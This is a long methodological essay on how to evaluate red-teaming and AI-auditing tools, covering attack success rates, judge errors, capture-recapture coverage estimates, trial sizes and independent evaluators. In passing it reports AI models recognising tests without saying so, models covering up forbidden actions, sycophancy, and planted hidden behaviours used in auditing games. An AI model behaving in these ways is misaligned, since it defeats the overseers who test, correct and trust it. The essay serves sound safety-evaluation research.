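Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a comparison of success rates is meaningful if the rates estimate quantities worth comparing and each rate measures its quantity accurately. Many published comparisons fail the first condition because the studies count attempts differently.

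Deng and colleagues divide the number of successful attacks by the number attempted. Many studies of jailbreaks instead count goals, such as getting instructions for a phishing website, and record a success if any of several attempts achieves the goal. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *K* independent attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

With a 1% chance per attempt and 392 attempts, this comes to 98%.

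The number 392 comes from a real study, which proposed a jailbreak that varies the settings controlling how randomly a model chooses its words. The study reported a success rate of 89%, against 31% for an established method, but the new method had 392 attempts at each goal and the established one had only one. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the experiment and counted one reply per prompt, the success rate stayed near 20% under all but the most random settings.

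When researchers sent 160 prompts to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with no jailbreak, 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. In an earlier study that allowed about 50 attempts, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88%, though with a different judge. A red-teaming tool that sends 100 variations of a prompt should therefore have to beat a script that sends the original prompt 100 times.

Even a single test can have more than one possible denominator. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt, or 1,640, but didn't report how many of those were harmful, so readers can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

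When a red-teamer uses each reply to plan the next message, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes 100 messages. By this standard, a second trial has to start over with a different person or without any memory of the first attempt.

### Who judges success

The judge may be a person, a simple program or another AI model, and all of them make mistakes. If *s* is the true success rate, the rate that researchers can expect to measure is:

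measured rate = *s* × (share of real successes recognised) + (1 − *s*) × (share of failed attacks wrongly counted)

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models, each of which fails under half of all attacks, and a judge that is right about 80% of the replies from each. The measured attack success rates could still be 46% for one model and 60% for the other, if most of the judge's errors on the first are missed successes and most of its errors on the second are failed attacks counted as successes. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem.

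The same thing can happen when researchers compare people with and without a tool. Suppose 5% of attacks really succeed in both conditions, and the judge recognises 90% of those successes. It wrongly counts 2% of the failed attacks made without the tool, but 10% of those made with it, because the tool's elaborate prompts produce rambling replies that look like compliance. The measured rates would be:

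- without the tool: 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 6.4%
- with the tool: 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14.0%

The tool would appear to have more than doubled the success rate, even though it had not improved the attacks. This could easily happen in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that common judges wrongly classify some made-up answers as compliance, and that two judges often wrongly classify a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful. They recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack method. In a study of a tool, experts could check a random sample of replies from each condition, and researchers could use the error rates to correct the result.

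An accurate judge is little help if the prompts aren't harmful. The 160 prompts that Chouldechova and colleagues reused came from a study that had labelled them as policy violations. One was about how creators of adult content manage their online presence. Among ten prompts about political activities, Chouldechova's team found one whose answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, two whose answers clearly would not, and seven borderline cases. A tool could raise the ASR by steering people towards questions like these, which sound forbidden but do little harm when answered.

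### Success against safe models too

Some attacks work on almost any model, so they reveal little about which models are safe. Kaur compares two hypothetical red-teaming campaigns that both succeed against 90% of unsafe models. One also succeeds against 10% of acceptable models, so it is nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable model as against an unsafe one (90% ÷ 10%). The other succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, so it is only 1.5 times as likely to fail against an acceptable model (15% ÷ 10%). A tool's makers would therefore need to report how often it succeeds against acceptable models as well as unsafe ones. The healthy models in some auditing games can provide the figure for acceptable models.

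An ASR of zero can also be less reassuring than it looks. If 520 independent prompts produce no failures, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.57%, or about one in 174. If the true rate were one in 1,000, there would be a 59% chance of seeing no failures. Software that generates many similar prompts makes this worse. By Kaur's approximation, if the 520 prompts come in groups of ten whose results have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 274 independent prompts:

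520 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.1) ≈ 274

A single successful attack can still be useful. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that much red-teaming only needs to show that a failure is possible, which one clear example can do.

### Distinct failures

Counting distinct failures avoids rewarding a tool for rewriting one successful attack 200 times. The same problem arises in fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of partly random inputs to make it crash. Many inputs can trigger the same bug, so a fuzzer can produce more crashes without finding more bugs.

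*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 32 fuzzing papers and found a problem with every evaluation. Only about a quarter counted bugs directly, while most counted crashing inputs and used a rule of thumb to remove duplicates.

To test such rules, Klees and colleagues ran two fuzzers, AFL and the newer AFLFast, on a small program called cxxfilt. They collected 57,142 crashing inputs that were unique under AFL's rule. They then built 812 later versions of the program and ran every input on each version to see which change stopped each crash. Nearly all the crashes came from nine bugs. AFLFast produced far more "unique" crashes than AFL, but its lead in actual bugs was small enough to be due to chance.

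Another common rule groups crashes by which functions were running at the time. It produced 595 groups for the nine bugs, and about 16% contained crashes from more than one bug. Someone who kept one crash from each group could therefore have discarded the only evidence of a bug.

Which fuzzer did better could also depend on how long the researchers ran the test. On another program, AFLFast was ahead of AFL after six hours but behind it after 24. A red-teaming tool that does best in a 12-minute session might likewise fall behind over a week.

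Deciding what counts as one failure is harder in an AI model than in ordinary software. Klees and colleagues treated software crashes as the same bug if one small correction stopped them all. But retraining a model changes many behaviours at once, so two unrelated failures may disappear together. Researchers could instead ask experts to group the failures by behaviour, without telling them which tool found each one. They could then publish the groups so that others can regroup the failures.

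Counts of real bugs can also mislead once people have a reason to inflate them. Fuzzing researchers often report how many CVEs (public identifiers for security vulnerabilities) they obtained. In *SoK*, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) checked 339 CVEs claimed in 35 papers. Only 43% were valid and had been fixed or at least acknowledged. Maintainers had ignored 20%, 11% were invalid, and the details of 26% weren't public. In one case, six CVEs referred to a single bug. A company that rewarded red-teamers for each failure they reported could expect them to inflate their counts in similar ways.

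Klees and colleagues recommended testing fuzzers on known bugs, including planted ones. But by 2024, according to Schloegel and colleagues, researchers considered LAVA-M, a popular set of planted bugs, flawed because its bugs were easy for fuzzers to find and unlike real ones. This is a good reason to check whether tools that do well on AuditBench also find problems nobody planted.

### Severity

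A simple count of harmful outputs gives a rude joke the same weight as usable instructions for poisoning someone. Severity ratings correct this, but a tool can raise them by exaggerating the danger or drawing people towards dramatic topics. Users may also copy the tool's rating, as many participants in Park and colleagues' study seem to have done.

Raters should judge each failure without seeing the tool's assessment, using a fixed scale that covers who could be hurt, how badly, and how easily an ordinary user could trigger the failure. Reporting the number of failures at each severity level is better than reporting an average. If a tool helps a team find the same three critical failures as before plus ten minor ones, the average severity falls even though the team still found everything it would have found without the tool.

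### Coverage and capture-recapture

The simplest measure of coverage is the share of categories on a checklist that a team has tested, but a tool can fill every category by putting one weak prompt in each. Several practitioners in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* warned that a dataset can achieve coverage with prompts that differ by only a few words. Nineteen of the paper's 22 practitioners worked only with single messages, so even complete coverage of their categories would miss failures that develop during a conversation.

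Ideally, coverage would be the share of all the model's problems that the team has found. Nobody knows the total, but capture-recapture can estimate it from the overlap between two searches. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains that software engineers have also used it to estimate how many defects an inspection missed.

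Suppose two teams search the same model separately. The first finds 40 problems and the second finds 30, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40 problems, or 30%. If it found the same share of all the problems, its 30 must be 30% of the total:

40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

The teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different problems, so their estimated coverage is 58%.

Now suppose a tool suggests the same attacks to both teams. They still find 40 and 30 problems, but they have 24 in common.

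| | Separate methods | Shared tool |
|---|---|---|
| Problems found by both teams | 12 | 24 |
| Different problems found | 58 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 50 |
| Estimated coverage | 58% | 92% |
| Coverage if the real total is 100 | 58% | 46% |

The tool makes coverage look much better because the teams searched alike, although together they found 12 fewer problems.

The calculation assumes that a problem found by one search is neither more nor less likely to be found by the other. If the teams divided the topics between them and had only six problems in common, the estimated total would rise to 200. Differences in difficulty lower the estimate, because both teams tend to find the easy problems and miss the hard ones, which increases the overlap. In Klees and colleagues' experiment, one bug accounted for more than 31,000 crashing inputs and another for only two.

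Someone also has to decide when two reports describe the same problem. Missing a match makes the estimated total too high, and a false match makes it too low.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method on incomplete records of AI agents' actions for which the true number of actions was known. In the main experiment, the estimate's 95% interval included the true number in 269 of 277 runs, after 23 runs with integrity problems were excluded. In a simulation, Theodoro made the other records 20% more likely to lose the actions that one record couldn't show. The interval then included the true number only 19% of the time but was barely wider than before, so a user couldn't have detected the problem from the result.

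A company therefore can't tell from the estimate whether its teams searched independently, so it has to ask whether they shared attacks, training or software. Keeping one team away from a new tool would make the overlap more informative and provide a baseline.

### False alarms

The share of a tool's reports that turn out to be wrong partly measures the burden it puts on other people, but a tool can lower that share by flagging only the most obvious failures. Suppose 1,000 replies contain 50 real failures. One tool flags ten replies, all correctly, and misses 40 failures. A second tool flags 200, of which 45 are real failures, and misses five. The first tool has no false alarms, but a team testing for dangerous medical advice would probably rather read the second tool's 155 false alarms than miss 35 more failures.

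Researchers therefore also need to measure missed failures by having experts read some replies that the tool didn't flag. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates false alarms by having experts check a sample. It also reports how often a vulnerability reappears in independent trials, which helps distinguish lasting weaknesses from one-off replies.

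False alarms can also make people less willing to act on real findings. Schloegel and colleagues warn that invalid vulnerability reports have this effect on software maintainers, and engineers at an AI company could react the same way.

### Fixes and recurrence

The share of findings that get fixed shows whether the reports are convincing and useful enough to act on. A tool can raise this share by reporting only problems that are easy to fix. A team that reports ten problems and gets eight fixed has a better rate than one that reports 100 and gets 30 fixed, but the second team gets 22 more problems fixed. Evaluations should therefore report the number and severity of the fixed problems beside the percentage.

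A low share can have causes other than the tool. In Schloegel and colleagues' sample, 14 of the ignored CVEs concerned software that its developers had abandoned or that hardly anyone used. In an AI company, engineers may leave a serious failure alone because the launch date is fixed. Recording the reason for each decision would distinguish a poor report from a good one that nobody had time to address.

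The next check is whether the failure comes back. Replaying the original attack shows whether the model still gives in to it, but one replay is weak evidence because models don't always give the same reply. If an attack works 10% of the time, a single replay will miss it 90% of the time. It takes 29 independent replays to reduce the chance of missing it below 5%:

0.9²⁹ ≈ 4.7%

A fix may also be too narrow, so that the model refuses the original prompt but complies when someone translates it, puts it in the past tense or turns it into a role-play. Kaur recommends reporting results on equivalent versions of a prompt and on types of attack that the test didn't already include. For a tool that saves attacks and reruns them, a falling recurrence rate is convincing only if the team also tries new versions that the engineers haven't seen.

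### When the model recognises the test

All these test results become less informative if a model recognizes that it is being tested, as Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes did without saying so. A model's belief that it is being tested is harder to notice when its written reasoning is harder to monitor.

A fall in the failure rate could therefore mean that the model has improved or that it has become better at recognizing tests. Test recognition can also distort comparisons between tools. If a tool's generated prompts look more artificial than handwritten ones, the model may behave better on them, making the tool seem worse at finding failures. A tool that makes tests more realistic may improve the audit by revealing more failures, even though this makes the model look less safe.

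Standard test prompts are often very different from those in ordinary use. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real questions to chatbots. By two measures of similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. Good results on these sets therefore don't guarantee good behaviour in ordinary conversations. The sets can still be useful, because real attackers may write similar prompts.

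Planted problems only partly solve this. Researchers can measure how often a tool exposes a model known to be unsafe, but Kaur notes that the result will overstate the tool's power if the real target recognises tests and the known unsafe model doesn't. Auditors can at least report how often a model showed signs of recognising a test, and check whether it behaves differently in recorded conversations with real users.

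### Problems discovered after release

Problems that appear after release are the closest measure of whether the released model is safer, but they are the hardest to use for judging a single tool, partly because serious incidents are rare. Suppose a company averages four a year and records only two in the year after it adopts a tool. Even if the underlying rate had not changed, it would record two or fewer about 24% of the time. The number of users may also have changed, so incidents per million conversations would be a fairer measure than the total.

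Some problems take much longer to discover than others. Many users could easily see the sycophancy in OpenAI's GPT-4o update, while a secret loyalty could go unnoticed for months. Some models have also tried to cover up forbidden actions, and when that happens, the date of discovery is a poor guide to when the problem began.

The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look for them. Suppose a company has 20 incidents in a year but detects only 20% of them, so it reports four. The next year it has ten incidents and better monitoring detects half, so it reports five. Its safety record appears to have got worse although the number of incidents has halved. If the company stopped looking, it would appear to have no incidents at all. One remedy is to run the new monitoring software on the previous year's records, if the company has kept them and users' privacy allows it.

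Examining individual incidents can be more informative than counting them. For each one, the company could check whether the red team had tested for that kind of failure, whether the tool had flagged it, and whether anybody had decided to release the model anyway. Better software would be unlikely to help if managers repeatedly ignored problems the tool had flagged, but a tool that widened the search might help if nobody had tested for those kinds of failure.

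### What would make a policy better

Attack success rates are a poor measure of a model policy, because a model that refused every request would have a rate of zero. For policy design, researchers need to know whether people interpret the rules consistently, whether the model behaves well on new cases, and whether users benefit.

In Lam and colleagues' scenario, Pam's rule suppresses endorsements in texts that also contain medical advice. To test how clear the rule is, researchers could give several reviewers the same 50 texts and ask whether it applies to each. One reviewer might count "many runners swear by magnesium" as an endorsement while another sees it as a neutral report. If a tool helps Pam write a definition that produces more agreement, the policy has become clearer. But making a rule cruder can also make it clearer. Everyone would interpret "never mention health" the same way,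 but that rule would make the feature useless for summarising a message from a doctor.

The next test is a blind comparison of the model's summaries of new texts. The texts should include harmless messages that resemble forbidden ones, since a policy can also fail by blocking too much. The judges need a standard other than the policy itself. If they check only whether the model followed Pam's rule, a bad rule will get a perfect score if the model always follows it. A doctor could instead judge whether each summary would mislead a patient.

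Outcomes for users are the most important and the hardest to measure. A company could randomly assign similar users to summaries written under the old and new policies, then check whether the users understood the medical advice and could tell it from advertising. Asking which summaries they liked would be easier, but people may prefer a confident recommendation to an accurate one.

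## How much evidence an adoption decision needs

A team needs less evidence to try a red-teaming tool for a week than to stop writing attacks by hand because of it, since a mistake would cost less. Suppose that adopting a useful tool brings a gain *G* and adopting a useless or harmful one brings a loss *L*. On average, adopting pays off if the probability that the tool is useful is greater than:

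*L* ÷ (*L* + *G*)

If a trial takes two days and a good tool would save 20, the threshold is 2 ÷ 22, or about 9%. If a bad tool would do nine times as much harm as a good tool would do good, the threshold is 90%. Berman and colleagues similarly note that a false claim that a tool is easy to use has less serious consequences than a false claim that it is effective.

### Four decisions

| Decision | What a mistake costs | Evidence to ask for |
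|---|---|---|
| Try the tool | A few days of work | A convincing demonstration |
| Add it to existing work | Time and attention taken from other testing | A fair comparison with a strong baseline, including false alarms |
| Replace existing work with it | Failures that the old method would have found | A larger comparison with the old method, and a record of what each one missed |
| Cite its results as grounds for releasing a model | Harm to users | A known detection rate on relevant problems, measured by outsiders |

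A tool added alongside existing work can still take people's attention away from that work. When the AI agent in AuditBench had Petri's summaries, it questioned the model much less, and human auditors might do the same. Still, a team can easily drop a tool it has added, so it can reasonably decide to add one based on a result with wide margins of error.

Replacing existing work takes more evidence, because a study that finds no significant difference doesn't show that two methods are equally good. The study may have been too small to detect a difference. The team should first decide how much worse the new method could be and still be acceptable. If both methods actually find 50% of problems, the team would need about 390 independent audits with each method to have an 80% chance of ruling out that the new one is more than ten percentage points worse. Even then, the two methods may find different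 problems, so it would be sensible to keep using the old one on a random sample of models after the switch.

A company that cites a clean audit as grounds for release needs to know how often such audits miss something. Suppose one model in ten has a serious hidden problem, auditors find a share *d* of these problems, and they never raise a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance that the model has a problem is:

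0.1 × (1 − *d*) ÷ [0.1 × (1 − *d*) + 0.9]

If 10% of models have a problem and auditors raise no false alarms, the chance that a model has a problem despite a clean audit is 6.7% when auditors find 35% of problems, 5.3% when they find 50%, and 1.1% when they find 90%. A tool that raised detection from 35% to 50% would be well worth having, but a clean audit using it would still be weak grounds for release.

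Teams can also go from trying a tool to relying on it without noticing. A tool brought in for a short trial in spring may be the only method anyone uses by autumn. This is less likely if each trial has an end date and a named person who will decide what happens then.

### Delay and false confidence

Strict standards can keep useful tools from people who need them, but adopting a harmful tool can be the worse mistake. Suppose a company audits 20 models in six months, ten of which have a hidden problem. If it waits six months for a tool that would raise detection by 15 percentage points, it misses an average of 1.5 problems that it could have found. If it immediately adopts a tool that lowers detection by 13 points, as honesty steering did for AuditBench's agent, it misses an average of 1.3 more problems than it would have without the tool. The losses are similar over those six months, but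 the harmful tool keeps lowering detection until somebody notices.

This is a good argument against requiring a trial before anyone may use a tool. Such a requirement would also stifle the rough early ideas that Greenberg and Buxton wanted to protect. The argument is weaker against requiring a trial before a tool replaces existing work, because the company can use the tool alongside that work in the meantime.

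The opposite objection is that weak standards create false confidence. IES (2026), the research institute of the US Department of Education, quotes the developer of a reading tool as saying, "it's not ready. But schools want to buy it." An AI company with a launch date has a similar reason to accept a tool too soon. One publication that Berman and colleagues reviewed warns that ease of use can lead people to trust a tool too much.

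Strict standards can also create false confidence if people treat a good result on one kind of model as approval for every kind. Evaluators should therefore state what a trial covered, but the case for requiring strict evidence before a replacement or a release still seems stronger than the case against it. A small company with no red team has nothing for a tool to replace, so even a mediocre tool may help, but the company shouldn't treat clean results as proof of safety.

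### The What Works Clearinghouse tiers

IES runs the What Works Clearinghouse, whose standard for school programmes AI companies could borrow from. In its handbook, the What Works Clearinghouse (2022) rates the quality of a study separately from its result. A randomised trial can get the top quality rating if few participants drop out. Reviewers then rate the evidence that the programme works:

| Rating | Main requirements |
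|---|---|
| Strong | A significant benefit, mainly from studies with the top quality rating, with at least 350 people at more than one site |
| Moderate | The same, but mainly from studies with the next quality rating, such as good quasi-experiments. A review of all the eligible studies can also qualify with only 20 people at more than one site, if the evidence comes mainly from top-rated studies |
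| Promising | A significant benefit, but at only one site or with too few people |
| Uncertain | No significant effect |
| Negative | Significant harm |

The Clearinghouse also has a tier for recommendations in its practice guides called "demonstrates a rationale", which doesn't require a good study of the effect. The tiers correspond roughly to decisions about alignment tools. A rationale is enough to try a tool, promising evidence may be enough to add it to existing work, and moderate or strong evidence is needed to replace existing work. No tier is designed for deciding whether a tool's results justify a release, because a significant benefit doesn't show how many problems remain.

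The tiers fit alignment tools badly in other ways. Few companies could find 350 professional auditors, and a trial with 350 students would meet the size requirement but show little about professionals. The tiers count people and sites, but a trial of an auditing tool also needs a variety of models and problems. A programme is listed under its best rating in any area, so a tool with strong evidence that it finds more failures could be listed as strong even if its effect on false alarms was uncertain.

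Slow reviews are another difficulty. IES reports that the Clearinghouse's most comprehensive reviews can take up to three years, whereas Anthropic presented three versions of Petri in about seven months. IES also reports that researchers have little incentive to repeat studies, and recommends that the Clearinghouse stop reviewing individual studies and focus on practical guides.

Education Innovation and Research, another American education programme, may be a better model for AI companies. It awards early-phase, mid-phase and expansion grants, and the size of each grant depends on how strong the earlier evidence is. A company could give a new tool to one team, then to several, and extend it further only as the evidence improved.

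### A trial of an auditing tool

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new tool helps its auditors find hidden behaviour. An outside group trains 24 models with different planted problems. It also gives eight models without planted problems a similar amount of extra training on harmless material, so that auditors can't identify the other 24 from the side effects of training. The tool's developers see none of these models before the trial.

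The group should plant the problems in several ways. Averaged across tools, Sheshadri and colleagues' agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. The group should also plant a variety of problems. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, sparse autoencoders raised the agent's successes from one to eight in 16 attempts, but they helped little on any type of model overall. A trial that used only that model would have greatly overstated their benefit.

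Each auditor investigates six models, three with the tool and three without. Each set of three contains two models with planted problems and one healthy model. The auditors know that some models are healthy but not how many. A computer assigns the models at random, and half of the auditors start with the tool.

Auditors working without the tool can use everything they normally use, plus a written list of strategies and a script that sends 100 varied questions at once. With or without the tool, they have four hours for each model and the same amount of time to practise beforehand.

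For each model, the auditor either describes one hidden behaviour and supplies conversations that demonstrate it, or reports finding none. Two experts compare the reports with the answers without knowing which reports came from the tool. An assistant first puts all the reports into the same format so that the tool's style doesn't reveal which ones it produced.

If an auditor reports a serious problem in a healthy model, or the wrong problem in any other model, the report normally counts as a false alarm. But the auditor may have found a real flaw that nobody planted, so another expert should try to reproduce each unexpected finding before anyone counts it as one.

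Before the first audit, the company records its main measure, its method of analysis and the result that would lead it to adopt the tool. It might require a significant increase in the share of planted problems found, and set a limit on the time engineers spend checking false alarms. If the tool passes, the company can roll it out to teams in stages and measure whether they find and fix more problems in ordinary work.

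### How many audits the trial needs

AuditBench's agent found 35.5% of planted problems with chat alone and more than 50% with the best tools, so a rise from 35% to 50% is a reasonable target. Researchers usually want 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. They also usually accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none. If every audit is independent, the number needed in each group is:

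(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.35 × 0.65 + 0.50 × 0.50) ÷ (0.50 − 0.35)² ≈ 167

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and 80% power.

Audits by the same person aren't independent, because a good auditor tends to do well on all of them. The intra-class correlation measures this similarity. It is 0 if one person's results are no more alike than different people's, and 1 if each person always gets the same result. Suppose each auditor does four audits, all with the tool or all without it, and the correlation is 0.2. The number needed in each group rises to:

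167 × (1 + 3 × 0.2) ≈ 267

That would take 67 auditors in each group, or 134 in total.

A crossover, or within-subjects, design compares auditors with themselves, so the correlation now helps and the trial needs only half as many people. With two audits in each condition, the number of audits needed per condition is:

167 × (1 − 0.2) ≈ 134

This takes 67 auditors in total. They would spend about 1,600 hours on audits, including those of the healthy models, which is close to one person's working year. A large AI company could spare that much time, though it might not have 67 auditors.

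The calculation assumes that the tool helps everyone equally and that people don't carry ideas from it into their later unassisted audits. If either assumption is wrong, the trial needs more people. The trial would also measure false alarms much less precisely. With one healthy model per auditor in each condition, a false-alarm rate of 20% would have to rise to about 40% before the trial had an 80% chance of detecting the change.

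### What twelve people can show

A study the size of Lam and colleagues', with 12 people, will probably reveal a common difficulty but will probably miss a moderate improvement:

| What there is to find | Chance that a 12-person study finds it |
|---|---|
| A difficulty that affects one user in four | 97% |
| A difficulty that affects one user in ten | 72% |
| A difficulty that affects one user in 20 | 46% |
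| A rise from 35% to 50%, with two audits per person in each condition | About 20% |
| A rise from 35% to 50%, with one audit each and six people per group | About 1% |

Finding a difficulty means that at least one participant runs into it, while finding an improvement means getting a statistically significant result. With six people in each group, even five successes with the tool and one without it would not be significant.

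The 12-person crossover study would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if the success rate doubled, from 35% to about 70%. The observed difference would have to exceed about 25 percentage points to be significant, so if the true gain were 15 points, every significant result would exaggerate it. Since researchers are more likely to publish significant results, readers could easily overestimate how much the tool helps.

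Twelve people can be enough for a measure that varies less. If the time a tool saves has a standard deviation of ten minutes across people, a 12-person crossover study would have an 80% chance of detecting an average saving of about nine minutes.

### Making the most of few auditors

Six 12-person crossover studies would provide 72 auditors, more than the 67 the trial needs. Companies could share the work if they agreed in advance on the baseline, the time limit, the planted problems and the marking. The Clearinghouse combines studies by giving more weight to the more precise ones. But an average can hide the fact that a tool helps at one company and hinders at another, so each company's results should also be available separately. If the companies agreed to publish all their results, failures would be reported too.

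This kind of cooperation has some precedent. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. A tool trial could require much less access, since the auditors could all work on the same specially trained open models.

The Clearinghouse also accepts single-case designs, in which researchers measure the same person or group repeatedly before and after a change. For example, every week three small teams might each search a new model for ten minor planted problems. One team gets the tool in week 5, another in week 8 and the last in week 11. If each team's results improve only when it gets the tool, practice or an easy week is unlikely to explain the improvement. Taking the tool away, another common single-case method, would be less informative because the teams would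 remember what they had learned from it.

AI investigators can help developers choose which tools to test with human auditors. A developer with ten versions of a tool could test them all with AI agents and give auditors only the best one or two. AuditBench's 896 attempts per configuration would be enough to detect a difference of six or seven percentage points if the attempts were independent. They aren't, but researchers can still learn far more from them than from a few dozen human audits.

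Because of the tool-to-agent gap, a poor score with an AI agent isn't always a good reason to reject a tool. One of AuditBench's models became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. A human auditor might have understood the same summaries. Developers should therefore check whether the tool failed to provide the evidence or the agent misread it. A human trial makes more sense if the agent misread it.

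### When a result expires

A trial shows how certain people did with one version of a tool on certain models. Any fixed shelf life for the result would be a guess, so it is better to decide in advance which changes call for a new test:

- Developers replace the AI model that runs inside the tool, or change the suggestions, flags or reports that people see.
- The company trains its models in a new way, or a new model is better at recognising tests.
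- People start using the tool for different work, such as auditing coding agents instead of chatbots.
- An incident reveals a problem that the tool should have helped to find.

Using a tool earlier in a model's development also counts as different work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model misses risks that arise long before release, for example while a company is using the model internally. Auditors who start examining unfinished models can't assume a tool will work as well on them as on finished ones.

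Most updates don't justify another 1,600 hours of auditing. The company could keep some planted problems in reserve and run AI investigators on them after each update. If the success rate fell noticeably, or one of the larger changes above occurred, the company could repeat the test with people. Someone other than the tool's developers should keep the reserved problems and replace some of them each time, because otherwise the developers may gradually tune the tool to those problems.

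A year-old result may be good enough for a team that uses a tool alongside other methods. For a decision to release a model, the evidence should come from the same version of the tool and from models trained in a similar way. A check every six months or so seems prudent even if nothing obvious has changed, since small updates add up.

Standards can also change. Evidence for ESSA (2026), a website that rates the evidence for school programmes, re-reviews its earlier ratings when it updates its criteria. A company that keeps its auditors' reports could have experts re-mark them under new rules without repeating the audits.

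### Who should run the study

The company can supply the auditors, and the tool's maker can teach them to use it. But both may want the tool to succeed, so neither should plant the problems, hold the answer key or grade the reports. In late 2026, outside assessors who could do these jobs began working inside two leading AI companies.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's criteria for independence include holding no equity in the company. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

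OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from Apollo Research, says six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them aligned or under control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own evaluations capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. This review is close to testing a tool, because it concerns the quality of the evaluations as well as the model. Apollo's six staff couldn't supply the 67 auditors for a trial, but they could prepare the models, keep the answers and organise the marking.

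NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the access falls short. A tool trial would depend less on such access, because assessors need the auditors' reports more than the company's secrets, and more on the right to publish an unfavourable result. OpenAI has made a useful start by agreeing that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

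Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. In a tool trial, blind marking and a fixed analysis would make it hard for friendship to affect the score. But an assessor who hopes to be invited back could still design an easy test, so a second outside group should check the plan and the planted problems before the trial begins.

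Some assessors also have their own products. Transluce offers Docent, a tool for analysing the behaviour of AI agents. Apollo promotes a product called Watcher, and Goodfire made the sparse autoencoders that Sheshadri and colleagues tested. This is hard to avoid, because the people who build such tools often understand them best. These assessors could still advise on a trial, but they shouldn't run one that involves their own tool or a competitor's.

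Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims. A company could claim, for example, that its auditors, using a particular tool, find at least half of the planted problems of a certain kind within four hours. The assessors would then choose problems that give the claim a real chance of failing, and publish the result either way.
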